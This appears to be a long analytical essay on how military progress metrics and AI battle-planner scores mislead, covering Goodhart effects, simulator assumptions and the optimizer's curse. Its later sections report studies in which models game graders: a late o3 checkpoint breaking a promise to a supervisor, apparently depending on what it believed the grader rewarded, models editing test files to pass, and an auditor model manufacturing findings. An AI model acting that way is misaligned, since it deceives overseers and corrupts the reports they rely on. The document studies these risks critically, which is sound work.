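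A measure can become misleading without anyone lying. Sotire describes how American forces in Iraq treated the number of people they detained as a sign of progress. In the summer of 2003, they took thousands of men from their homes, often at night and in front of their families. Some units detained relatives to draw out a suspect. The count could be accurate, but Sotire argues that the raids turned neutral families into enemies, so a higher count meant a stronger insurgency.

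He gives another example from Anbar province in 2006, where senior officers praised units for finding hidden weapons. A Marine battalion's operations officer recalled that sweeps for these caches increased significantly. Suppose a battalion goes from ten sweeps a week to thirty, and the number of caches it finds rises from four to nine. That count has more than doubled, but the average sweep finds fewer caches, and the enemy may still have plenty of weapons.

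Sotire's evidence for both cases is suggestive but weak. Attacks in Iraq rose while units were detaining more people and finding more weapons, but a growing insurgency would also give soldiers more people to detain and more weapons to find. The attacks might have risen faster without the raids. Sotire is partly relying on the kind of correlation that McCormick warns about.

An accurate measure can become misleading once decisions depend on it. In an invented example, a commander has ten days to work. A day of real work adds one point to security and one to his score. A day of padding, such as searching ground where old weapons are easy to find, adds three points to his score and nothing to security. If nobody cares about the score, he has no reason to pad, and his score of 10 correctly indicates 10 points of security. If his promotion depends on the score alone, he does best by padding every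 day, which gives him a score of 30 and no security. Most officers would stop well short of that because they care about the war, but a planning program that searches for the highest score would pad every day.

How far and how fast a measure decays depends on how easily people can move it without achieving what it stands for, and Goodhart's law does not predict either. In the invented case, suppose inspectors sometimes catch padding and strike out the points. Once they catch it more than two-thirds of the time, a padded day earns less than one point on average, and real work earns more. A measure that the enemy or the weather largely controls is also harder to pad than one the unit produces itself.

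The law doesn't explain every bad number either. Averaging ordered grades is unsound even if nobody acts on the result, and a commander can wrongly credit his patrols even in a private diary. The law also applies to words, which people overlook when they cite it as a reason to give up measuring. A general can pad a written report too if his reputation depends on it.

### Numbers against narratives

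Connable would rely less on totals and more on written reports from people who know a place. The abstract of his 2012 RAND study, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), attributes the poor state of assessment in counterinsurgency to an "overreliance" on aggregated figures. He thinks quantitative analysis has saved thousands of lives, for example in finding submarines in the Second World War and countering roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but that it suits those problems much better than judging whether a government is winning over its people.

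His best example is a report on Phong Dinh province for February 1968, the month after the Tet offensive began. The advisers there described serious threats to the whole American effort and made clear recommendations. They could write about what they knew and say what they didn't, which a worksheet with a box for every indicator discouraged. In 1969, the headquarters in Saigon limited such reports to four pages.

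Downes-Martin (2011), in *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken*, calls the assessment process there untrustworthy and thinks commanders who endorse its results risk their credibility. He believes regional commanders already have the authority and means to fix it. As Mushen and Schroden summarise his argument, the doctrine of the time used mathematics far too simple for a counterinsurgency and assumed an ability to model such wars that nobody has.

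Schroden (2011) is more pessimistic in *Why Operations Assessments Fail*, arguing that attempts to measure progress in Afghanistan were doing more harm than good, for fundamental reasons that go beyond the choice of metrics. One of his complaints is that the military does not train the people who produce or use assessments. He later helped to design the 2012 Afghanistan assessment, which used written grades, and recommends it as a best practice. His opinion is informed, but this is another case of someone assessing his own work.

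Schroden has also defended particular numbers. While working with the Marines in Anbar, he used the ratio of attacks started by friendly forces to attacks started by the enemy. It rested on a theory that insurgents survive by choosing when to fight, so a force that takes the initiative away from them is making progress. A staff with such a theory can see why a number matters, which the Saigon reports rarely explained. But the ratio would be easy to pad. A force that starts 30 attacks while the enemy starts 60 can double its ratio from 0.5 to 1 by making 30 more raids, even if the enemy attacks as often as before. Schroden also valued the number of tips from civilians, who risked revenge by giving them. Units would find it harder to produce tips themselves, though they could still buy bad ones.

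Other writers, including Ethan Kapstein and Joshua Foust, still think the main problem is a lack of the right metrics. Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon's analysis of the war in Vietnam, took a similar view in the 1980s. He admitted that his data were poor but held that the method was sound.

The strongest argument for numbers is that people distort narratives too, and outsiders have more trouble catching the distortion. In his narrative assessment of September 1967, Westmoreland wrote that the enemy had again failed to gain a major victory, and that the morale and fighting spirit of South Vietnamese units in one region "continue to be good". He gave no evidence, and no later discovery could prove "good" wrong. A body count is at least a definite claim. If a unit reports 100 dead fighters but only five captured rifles, anyone can ask why it found so few weapons.

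People also distort the record by choosing what to show. Paul McCloskey, a congressman and former Marine, visited the Saigon headquarters and could not recall hearing of a single unfavourable trend. He also saw a manual instructing staff to give visiting members of Congress only favourable facts. Such omissions may be harder to notice in prose than in a chart, where readers can see that months are missing and ask for them.

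The Phong Dinh advisers and Westmoreland both worked for the same headquarters and both wrote prose, but the advisers wanted problems fixed, while Westmoreland was defending the conduct of a war. A report's purpose seems to affect its honesty more than whether it contains words or figures. Connable judges in retrospect that the advisers' reports were more honest and more accurate than the numbers, but nobody has checked a random sample of both against what was happening in the same hamlets.

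The American aid agency's stabilisation unit in Kabul had joined the move away from fixed measures by 2012. In a statement quoted by NDU Press (2017), it asked for "creative, flexible, pragmatic, and contextual thought" in judging its programmes. Good analysts think that way, but a command can also use that flexibility to excuse a bad year.

### Checking reports against the ground

The dispute has lasted so long partly because almost nobody has systematically compared reports with the facts. An independent audit could do this. If a coalition grades 400 districts, for example, auditors who do not work for the commander could choose 40 at random, keep the list secret until the grades are in, and send their own people to grade those districts by the same definitions. Written grade levels, like those of the 2012 Afghanistan assessment, would help because both teams could use them.

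The direction of the errors matters more than their number. Suppose the auditors agree with the staff in 26 districts and disagree in 14. If the only problem is vague definitions, the staff should have graded too high about as often as too low. If it graded too high in 12 districts and too low in 2, chance would produce a split that favourable to the staff only about once in 150 audits. In that case, someone is either deliberately inflating the grades or sincerely too optimistic.

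The auditors could separate those explanations by comparing districts where the grade affects a decision with districts where it does not. In Afghanistan, the first group could have been the districts due to pass to Afghan control, where a poor grade could embarrass the commanders who had promised the handover. If grades were too high in those districts and about right elsewhere, the use of the measure would be the likely cause, and a new list of metrics would probably develop the same problem. If the errors were equally large everywhere, the critics who want better measures would have the stronger case. Auditors should test written reports the same way, marking each factual claim as true, false or too vague to check.

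Audits would also change behaviour, though perhaps less than their supporters hope. In the invented case with ten days of effort, striking out the padded points would not be enough to deter a commander whose district had a one-in-ten chance of a visit, even if auditors found them all. He would have to lose more than 17 points for each padded day they found. The coalition would need harsher penalties or more visits, and harsh penalties give officers a reason to obstruct the auditors.

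Secrecy and poor record-keeping are more ordinary obstacles. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in Afghanistan in 2009, wanted to publish the coalition's assessments so academics and journalists could examine them, but his superiors overruled him. In Iraq, analysts spent years removing duplicates and errors from the military's main database of attacks. Mushen and Schroden report that the corrected version seems to have disappeared after the American withdrawal, while the uncorrected one survives.

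## What machine planners are scored on today

Companies and military laboratories now build software that drafts military plans. Most of the scores they publish measure how fast the software works and whether a force could carry out its plans. Others count casualties in a simulated battle. Those counts depend on a theory of how the enemy behaves, which is what Mattis and the airmen disagreed about.

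### Speed and validity

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has compared machine planners with people in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers get about two weeks to build tools for one part of a headquarters' work, and military staff try them in a simulated battle at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the Air Force has mapped more than fifty decisions that make up command and measures each new tool against what people already achieve.

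In the first experiment, the tools looked for things a commander could act on. Staff using them decided seven times as fast and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The machines made errors about as often as people did. The staff had already fought a similar battle without the tools, so practice may explain part of their gain.

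The second experiment, in July 2025, was about matching weapons to targets, and its results show how much a speed score depends on what the organisers count. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the machines made recommendations sixteen times as fast as people (DefenseScoop, *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a general said that people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. That makes the tools 120 times as fast at delivering a set of plans, and 400 times as fast per plan.

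Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about twenty problems in an hour. One company's recommendations in the experiment were about 70 per cent valid, though a single correction would have raised that above 90. At 70 per cent, a list of 6,000 contains 1,800 faulty entries, and a person would need almost 17 hours to check all 6,000 at ten seconds each. The errors were also subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The tools ranked their suggestions, so nobody would have to read the whole list, but this makes the quality of the ranking far more important than the number of solutions.

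That autumn, in the third experiment, the tools had to generate whole courses of action for tasks such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent.

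Ohlund himself listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had chosen unfamiliar problems and put the staff under stress, and the staff had to work with unclassified stand-ins for the systems they knew. Both sides received about twenty pages of briefing, which only the people forgot under pressure. The company with the best tool had reworked all the data beforehand so its software could process it.

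The comparison is also between the best of seven teams' tools and typical human performance. Suppose seven equally good tools each get 80 per cent of their plans right in the long run, and judges grade thirty plans from each. The top scorer will reach nearly 90 per cent by luck. That much luck can't explain a gap between 97 and 48, but it is a reason to expect the best tool to score somewhat lower next time. Neither account names the judges or says how many plans they graded.

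A plan is valid if the force could carry it out. The tools considered fuel, time, routes and risk, and the briefing included the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. Validity comes before the first level in the sequence from task to end state, because nobody has yet performed the task. A plan to bomb the three substations would pass if the aircraft had enough fuel and the right bombs, even if the air defences had their own generators.

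In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for identifying objects, matching forces to them and generating courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one tasking and could now finish five or six in that time. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way, and the early trends he described were about speed and the number of options. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, another official account, mentions "process execution metrics" but gives no figures for plan quality. It also quotes Ohlund as saying the experiments had begun to focus on game theory. That could bring them closer to the old dispute, since game theory deals with opponents who choose their moves in response to yours.

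### Expert approval

Other developers ask experts for their opinion. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, three language models' answers to five questions about tactics. On the advantage of flying in a pair instead of alone, two models averaged 4.67 and the third 4.00, a difference of only two points in the pilots' combined ratings (14 against 12). The models drew on one chapter of a published manual, so a high rating probably meant that an answer agreed with what the pilots had learned, and it is weak evidence of what an opponent would do.

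DARPA's SCEPTER programme aims to find courses of action that would surprise human planners. Its software, as DARPA's *SCEPTER* describes it, explores battles with up to 10,000 simulated participants at 10,000 to 100,000 times real-time speed. At the higher speed, three weeks of fighting would take about 18 seconds. More detailed simulators and human reviewers then check a few of the best plans.

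One contractor's method is much like the influence nets of the Joint Forces Command era. Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (2023) describes how the research organisation Parallax has military experts draw a scenario as a flowchart of events and possible responses. A retired Air Force master sergeant drew one with almost a thousand events. Someone marks the situations as good or bad, and the software runs through the chart repeatedly to find the best paths. The software can find a path the sergeant overlooked, but only among the responses he thought of.

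Aaron Kofford, the manager of DARPA's SCEPTER programme, said in 2023 that planning experts would decide whether it was useful. That is a reasonable test of a tool meant to help them, but it works poorly for surprising plans, because an expert may reject or admire a plan just because it is unfamiliar, and neither reaction shows whether the plan would work. DARPA says it wants strategies that can compete with human planners in trusted simulations, but its description of the programme includes no results from such a contest.

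### Casualties in a simulated battle

A simulation can at least play out a plan. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) compared a commander trained by reinforcement learning with a rule-based one by casualties in a military simulator, and evaluated the trained commander over 100 simulated battles. *Self Generated Wargame AI* (2023) found that a language model made much better decisions in a simulated wargame than the usual learned and rule-based programs.

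In *COA-GPT*, US Army researchers Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave a language model extracts from military doctrine and had it write courses of action for a battle in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. They ran each version of the planner 50 times, and on average it did better than the reinforcement-learning programs they compared it with. A commander could also correct its plans in ordinary language before approving one. But the result shows only that the planner was better at beating a computer game's enemy.

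In a small Army experiment reported in *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) trained a simulated squad of about ten soldiers to destroy an enemy squad of the same size in a mock village at an Army training centre in California. The squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and lost 5 if the enemy destroyed it. It also earned 0.45 points for each enemy death and lost 0.50 points for each friendly death. To guide the squad towards the fight, the scoring added 0.002 points for every decision that brought it closer to the enemy and subtracted 0.0008 for every decision that took it further away.

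Corbett trained the squad five times with different settings:

| Training run | Average reward | Enemy kills per battle | Friendly losses per battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No points for individual deaths | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

The three runs with the highest rewards killed nobody, although the task was to destroy the enemy. Only the last run killed anyone, and its reward is not directly comparable with the others because that run could not earn points for individual kills.

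Corbett thinks the training settled too early on a mediocre route. The scoring may be another reason. A battle could last 5,000 decisions, so a squad that kept getting closer could earn up to 10 points without firing. Even a squad that stepped back and forth for the whole battle would earn 3. A fight between equal squads was worth slightly less than zero points on average, because the 5-point prizes cancel out and a friendly death loses more points than an enemy death earns. Corbett doesn't report how the squads moved, so both explanations may be right.

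The scoring rewarded performance by giving points for getting closer, and these far outweighed the points for the result. The failure is visible only because Corbett published the kills next to the rewards. A chart of the rewards alone would have shown successful learning in less than the six hours Corbett allowed for planning.

Corbett's proposed remedy is to start from the human leader's own plan. One method would train the squad to imitate that plan and ignore the points. Another would start with the plan and try to improve on it by earning more points, so the squad could still exploit a badly chosen reward. Corbett had not yet tested either method.

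### The simulator's enemy

The battle in Corbett's simulator takes place in a village, but soldiers cannot enter the buildings, so a squad that trained there would never face an enemy shooting from a window. Soldiers also cannot call for artillery or send scouts ahead. Corbett acknowledges these limits but thinks the simulator is still useful for estimating how long a march will take or at what range the shooting will start.

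The same problem affects any measure of effectiveness that a simulator produces. Suppose a planner is choosing between two ways to silence an air defence network. The simulator's builders assumed that 90 per cent of crews stop transmitting when the grid fails, because they have no generators. Bombing the command posts silences 70 per cent. The planner will recommend bombing the grid. If most of the real crews do have generators and only 40 per cent fall silent, the command posts were the better choice. A million more runs would not correct the error, because every run uses the same assumption. The simulated fall in radar emissions comes from that assumption, even though it looks like an observed change in the enemy.

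Some parts of a military simulator rest on solid evidence, because engineers can measure things like a missile's range or an aircraft's fuel consumption. A scientist at BAE Systems, another SCEPTER contractor, told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon has spent decades refining simulations with detailed and often secret data on real weapons. BAE trains simpler, faster copies of these simulations, and human experts have to judge which details a copy can leave out. If they leave out the enemy's generators, the software will overestimate the effect of attacks on the grid in every plan it finds.

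DARPA wants such copies to judge plans as well as find them. In *Improving Battle Planning through AI* (2025), a list of answers to prospective bidders, DARPA says its existing methods can take three hours or more to judge an hour of fighting. It would like to judge plans much faster, for example three weeks of fighting in 500 seconds, and expects to supply more than 100,000 plans.

DARPA will measure a copy's accuracy against the simulation or data that its makers built it from. When a bidder asked what evidence of the truth would be available and suggested historical cases, DARPA offered examples of plans that trusted analysts had already judged. Comparing a copy with the original will show where they differ, but not the errors they share. Errors in the original are most likely in models of morale and civilian opinion, which DARPA would welcome. DARPA will also provide plans for every side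 and doesn't expect the models to handle random enemy behaviour, so the simulated enemy can react only in ways already written into its plan.

To check a simulator against real operations, its builders would give it only what planners knew on the first day of a past campaign, then compare the enemy reactions it generated with what the enemy actually did. DARPA describes no such test for SCEPTER or for the faster models. Military laboratories may run such tests in secret, and they could use the war with Iran as a recent case.

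The Air Force hopes that AI can simulate a better enemy in wargames. Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that it plans to use the same AI tools for both sides (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Software that plays the enemy can surprise a planner in ways that a script cannot. But if one tool plays both sides, it may give the enemy American habits, as the controllers of Millennium Challenge did when they assumed that Van Riper would switch to satellite phones. Niewood warned that adversaries "may think differently than we do". He also said that nobody really knows how to include the fog of war, even for the American side, and suggested that simulated personalities for commanders might help.

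Deptula, who now runs the institute that hosted Niewood, suggested that simulating decisions would be especially useful for China, which has not fought a major regional war recently. The lack of a recent war would also make those simulations especially hard to check.

### AI in the war with Iran

By then, the Maven Smart System had already helped to generate and rank targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Palantir built the system, which ran Anthropic's language model Claude. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that the pace of targeting would have been inconceivable five years earlier. Pace is a measure of performance, and a headquarters can raise it without bringing the enemy any closer to giving in.

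Summers explains that British doctrine splits a targeting decision into two questions. A legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike the target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Fairly well-defined rules cover the legal question, but the policy question depends on how the strike affects everyone else. A lawful strike may anger a country whose support is needed for a peace settlement, or lead local people to stop giving the attacker information. Summers sees no fixed rule for judging these effects on the objective and the end state. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements should stay with people.

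Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports a claim that sits higher on the ladder. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, credited an AI tool with saving many aircraft in an American operation that spring. Aircraft saved is a sensible measure for a tool that protects aircraft, just as ships saved was for the guns on merchant ships. As with the guns, supporting the claim requires comparing similar flights with and without the tool, or at least carefully estimating the losses without it.

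Language models are also starting to be used in planning whole campaigns. Corbett cites Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that supports planning for an entire theatre of war. A check on fuel and weapons covers much of what can go wrong with a single air strike, but much less of what can go wrong with a campaign plan, which may fail because a government refuses to give way.

### Have the obstacles of 2008 gone?

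Many of the practical complaints about effects-based operations were about the labour and time needed to assemble each operational net assessment by hand. Software can now process a briefing in moments and retain its contents, and it may soon be able to keep its information about the enemy up to date. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA releases DISCORD solicitation* describes a programme to generate tactical options from live sensor data and detailed simulation.

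Speed also makes it practical to test plans against many assumptions about the enemy instead of one. In the air defence example, a fast simulator could test both plans against every assumption from 40 to 90 per cent of crews falling silent. The planner would see that bombing the grid is better only if the figure is above 70 per cent, and could ask for intelligence on generators before choosing. Paul Davis recommended this kind of exploratory analysis to Joint Forces Command in 2001, and it no longer needs a team of analysts for every question. A staff that can replan in a minute also needs to predict less, because it can wait for the enemy to react and then respond.

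Sceptics can answer that all this speeds up a part of planning that was never the main problem. In Lebanon in 2006, Halutz had targets and the means to hit them. He misjudged what Hezbollah would do next, and producing a target list faster would not have corrected that error.

Faster planning gives a staff more plans to choose from, which can make it more confident in its choice without making success more likely. In the port closure example, picking the best-looking of twenty equally good plans raised the apparent chance of success from 0.33 to about 0.50. With 100,000 such plans, the number DARPA expects to supply, it would rise to about 0.73 if the forecast errors were independent.

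Faster planning and live data can both help, and which matters more depends largely on how soon the enemy's reaction becomes visible. If a mobile launcher stays in place for twenty minutes, cutting the planning time from 19 minutes to one leaves time to reach it. If the staff must wait two days to see whether lorries bring generators to the air defences, the same reduction shortens the cycle by less than 1 per cent. Live data would help more in that case if it revealed the lorries on the first morning.

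The sceptics' case would be much weaker if a machine planner could forecast enemy reactions better than the base rate, which is a realistic possibility given language models' progress on general forecasting questions. The DASH results cannot show whether a planner can do this, because a plan can be 97 per cent valid whatever the enemy does next. A simulator score cannot show it either if the simulator's builders chose the enemy's reactions. Planners would still have to wait for political decisions. Milosevic took 71 days to accept NATO's terms, and a staff that could replan every minute would have spent nearly all that time waiting for his answer.

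## Three ways to score the outcome of a machine-made plan

Most scores that developers publish today leave out the enemy's response. To score what a plan would achieve, a developer must first decide how far the score should reach along the chain from task to end state. A simulator can forecast the final effect, including the enemy government's decision. The score can instead stop at the last result that engineers can predict and the staff can check. Or reviewers can grade the written plan against a standard, without forecasting anything.

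To compare these designs, suppose the air defence network around the invader's capital draws its electricity from three substations. A machine planner proposes bombing the substations on the first night and the depot that holds the invader's mobile generators on the second. For the next ten days, aircraft would attack any command post that transmits. The planner predicts that coalition bombers could then fly over the capital and that the invader would withdraw within two months.

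### Scoring the final effect

Under the first design, a simulator runs the war a thousand times and counts how often the invader withdraws within sixty days. Suppose it withdraws in 26 per cent of the runs. That figure is the product of three estimates: a 76 per cent chance that the network stays down for ten days, an 85 per cent chance that the bombers then fly with light losses, and a 40 per cent chance that the government then gives way.

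This score measures the outcome the commander wants. Unlike the other two designs, it can compare the air strikes with a naval blockade or an offer of talks, so it can show that the network isn't worth attacking at all. It also counts harm that appears late. If blackouts in hospitals make the public more willing to fight on, the plan loses points, provided the simulator models that reaction.

Most of the doubt is in the last estimate. Engineers and airmen have evidence for the first two, but the 40 per cent is a theory about a handful of people. If 20 or 60 per cent would be just as easy to defend, the plan's score could be anything from 13 to 39 per cent, and the plan could be better or worse than a blockade that scores 31.

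### Scoring what engineers can check

The second design scores only effects in closed systems such as the power grid. Here the planner forecasts that 36 of the enemy's 40 radar sites will lose mains power for at least three nights. The commander decides whether that is worth the risk to the aircrews.

The staff can check most of this forecast within days. If only 28 sites lose power, engineers can find out why and correct their model of the grid before the next strike. The staff may get hundreds of such checks in one campaign, but they can check a forecast of the enemy government's behavior only once per war, often months later. The commander still has to guess what that government will do, but the guess isn't hidden in a score, and he is accountable for it. Mattis allowed much the same exception in 2008.

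A planner scored this way can do well on the wrong task. If every radar site has a buried generator, the radars keep running, but the plan still earns 36 out of 40. The planner might also black out the whole capital to gain the last four sites, because cutting power to hospitals doesn't lower the score. A commander would probably notice both faults in a set of ten plans. But if the planner has written 10,000, the commander sees only the few with the highest scores, so scoring has already determined part of the decision that the design was supposed to leave to him.

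### Grading the plan on paper

Reviewers could also grade plans against written levels, as the coalition graded its campaign in Afghanistan in 2012. The levels might be:

| Level | What the plan contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Targets and timings |
| 2 | The effect wanted, and an observation that would show it |
| 3 | Each assumption that links the targets to the effect, with evidence for it |
| 4 | The enemy's likeliest countermoves, a response to each, and a date for giving up |

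Each level includes everything in the levels below it. If the plan says that a fall in radar emissions would show success, it reaches level 2, but it falls short of level 3 because it offers no evidence that the radar sites lack their own generators. A reviewer can return it with that objection before anyone flies. Reviewers can also use knowledge that nobody has put into a simulator. For example, an engineer may remember selling the enemy forty diesel generators.

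A campaign assessment can describe results, such as a governor who now lives in his province. A plan has no results yet, so these levels describe only its text. A planner could reach level 3 by inventing a convincing intelligence report, so someone has to check the evidence. At twenty minutes per plan, a reviewer would need more than 3,300 hours to check 10,000 plans, which gives developers a strong reason to use a language model as the judge.

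### What happens when the highest score wins

Suppose every plan the machine produces has the same true chance of success, 26 per cent. The simulator's estimates are right on average, but their errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. As in the port closure example, the plan with the highest estimate will usually be one whose error was large and favourable.

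The size of the bias depends on the number of plans. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error is below x standard deviations, the chance that all *n* errors are below x is Φ(x)ⁿ. For 100 plans, the largest error has a median of about 2.46 standard deviations and a mean of about 2.5.

| Number of plans | Average error of the top plan, in standard deviations | What the top plan appears to offer | What it offers |
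|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 33% | 26% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 38% | 26% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 46% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 57% | 26% |

This effect is almost negligible when a staff compares three plans by hand, but a machine that compares 10,000 appears to have found a plan with better than even odds when it has not. Smith and Winkler named the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that the chosen option does worse than estimated on average, even when the estimates are unbiased.

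Real plans differ in value, which reduces the expected disappointment. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their own paper, give figures for three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the true value of the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall drops to 0.54 if the true values are 1 apart, and to 0.07 if they are 3 apart. The original paper, which named the curse, had understated the shortfall for a spacing of 1 as 0.22.

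The same reasoning applies to 100 plans. For the next table, we assume that the plans' true worth also follows a normal curve. All values are in standard deviations of the simulator's error, with the average plan at zero.

| Spread of true worth | Score of the top plan | Its true worth | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 0.8 |

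Searching through more plans is then worthwhile. With a spread of 1, going from 10 plans to 10,000 raises the true worth of the top-scoring plan from 1.1 to 2.7, but it raises the overestimate in its score by the same amount. A plan's true worth probably has a limit, since an attack on an air defence network can do no more than silence it. If the errors have no such limit, further searching eventually adds mostly to the overestimate.

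A staff that knows the spread of the plans' true worth and the spread of the scoring error can correct the score. If both spreads are 1, half of any plan's lead over the average is error, so the staff should halve the lead. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Willkler and a similar paper published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which makes this kind of correction. For a machine planner, the hard part is finding the spread of true worth, because hardly any of the plans will ever be carried out.

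If the simulator makes the same error on every plan, such as overrating each one by ten points, the ranking doesn't change, but the commander may attack when he shouldn't.

An error in the simulator often affects only one family of plans. For example, every plan that attacks the grid depends on what the simulator assumes about generators, while plans that attack command posts do not. Suppose that 10,000 equally good plans fall into ten families, and that all the plans in a family have the same error. The top plan's score is then only 1.5 standard deviations too high, because there are ten independent errors rather than 10,000. But a planner that learns from its scores will produce more and more plans from the most overrated family, so the commander may receive twenty plans that are all wrong for the same reason.

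### When the planner learns what the grader likes

Selection exaggerates scores even if the planner learns nothing. Training can make this worse, because the planner may learn to produce whatever the grader overrates.

This can happen to features that no one intended to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The researchers rewarded only the quality of the action and tracked a separate trait. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

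Suppose half of a planner's drafts predict that the enemy's command "will collapse", and judges approve 60 per cent of those drafts and 40 per cent of the others. If the planner learns to imitate only the approved drafts in each round, the share that predict collapse rises from 50 per cent to 60, 69 and then 77 over three rounds. This happens even though nobody asked for such predictions, and whether or not they are true.

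A more capable planner might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They studied saved copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. In one test, a copy from late in the run answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

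To measure the tendency, the researchers trained two versions of each copy on invented articles, memos and textbooks. One version learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the models broke the promise:

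| Stage of training | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. But the evidence comes from short, mostly simple tasks and one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji tried and failed to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this kind of training. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the invented documents didn't work well enough.

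Researchers are also trying to explain which habits training spreads. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training methods. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a toy model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every simulator, while a trick that exploits one simulator helps only in that one.

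### Does this apply to planning?

None of these experiments involved military plans, but a simulator can grade a plan automatically, much as a test program grades code. Users eventually discover that bad code doesn't work, whereas wars are too rare to correct a planner in the same way. The grader may be the planner's only source of feedback during training.

Some kinds of cheating carry over to a planner only if it controls how its results are measured. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks, and which had learned to pass by editing the test files. A planner that only proposes targets could not do anything similar, but one that also scheduled reconnaissance flights could send drones when it expected the radars to be quiet.

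Reward-seeking is a risk mainly for language models that developers train further on planning scores. A search program that tries combinations of targets has no beliefs about its grader, so it cannot seek approval, although it will still find the simulator's errors.

It is difficult to forecast how such a model would behave in a new war. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It states that the field still lacks a principled understanding of how an agent's training shapes its behaviour in new settings.

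Developers can also reward good behaviour directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk, to study whether those traits carry over to other kinds of task. Some of the earlier evidence of cheating also looks weaker now. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examines the finding that training on human approval teaches models to mislead people. In the one simulated setting it checked, mistakes in the experiment's set-up produced all of the apparent cheating. The re-examination did not repeat the experiments with human judges.

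Selection error will therefore affect any planner that picks the best of many uncertain scores. It is still unknown whether planners also learn to produce plans their graders prefer. Developers could investigate this with the same two-version test, in which one version would read that graders prefer air strikes and commanders prefer blockades, and the other would read the opposite.

### Choosing judges

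The third design depends most on the judge's honesty and attention. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. A military planner could earn level 3 in the same way, by giving evidence that sounds good but doesn't support its claims.

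Rosu and Wang got more reliable results when the judge compared two investigations of the same target. They also had to include targets with nothing to hide, so that the model wouldn't learn to accuse everyone. A developer of planners could likewise have judges compare two plans for the same situation, and include situations in which the right plan is to leave the substations alone. But a comparison shows only which plan is better, and both may be bad, so the staff still needs written levels to decide whether either is good enough.

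### A bar instead of a contest

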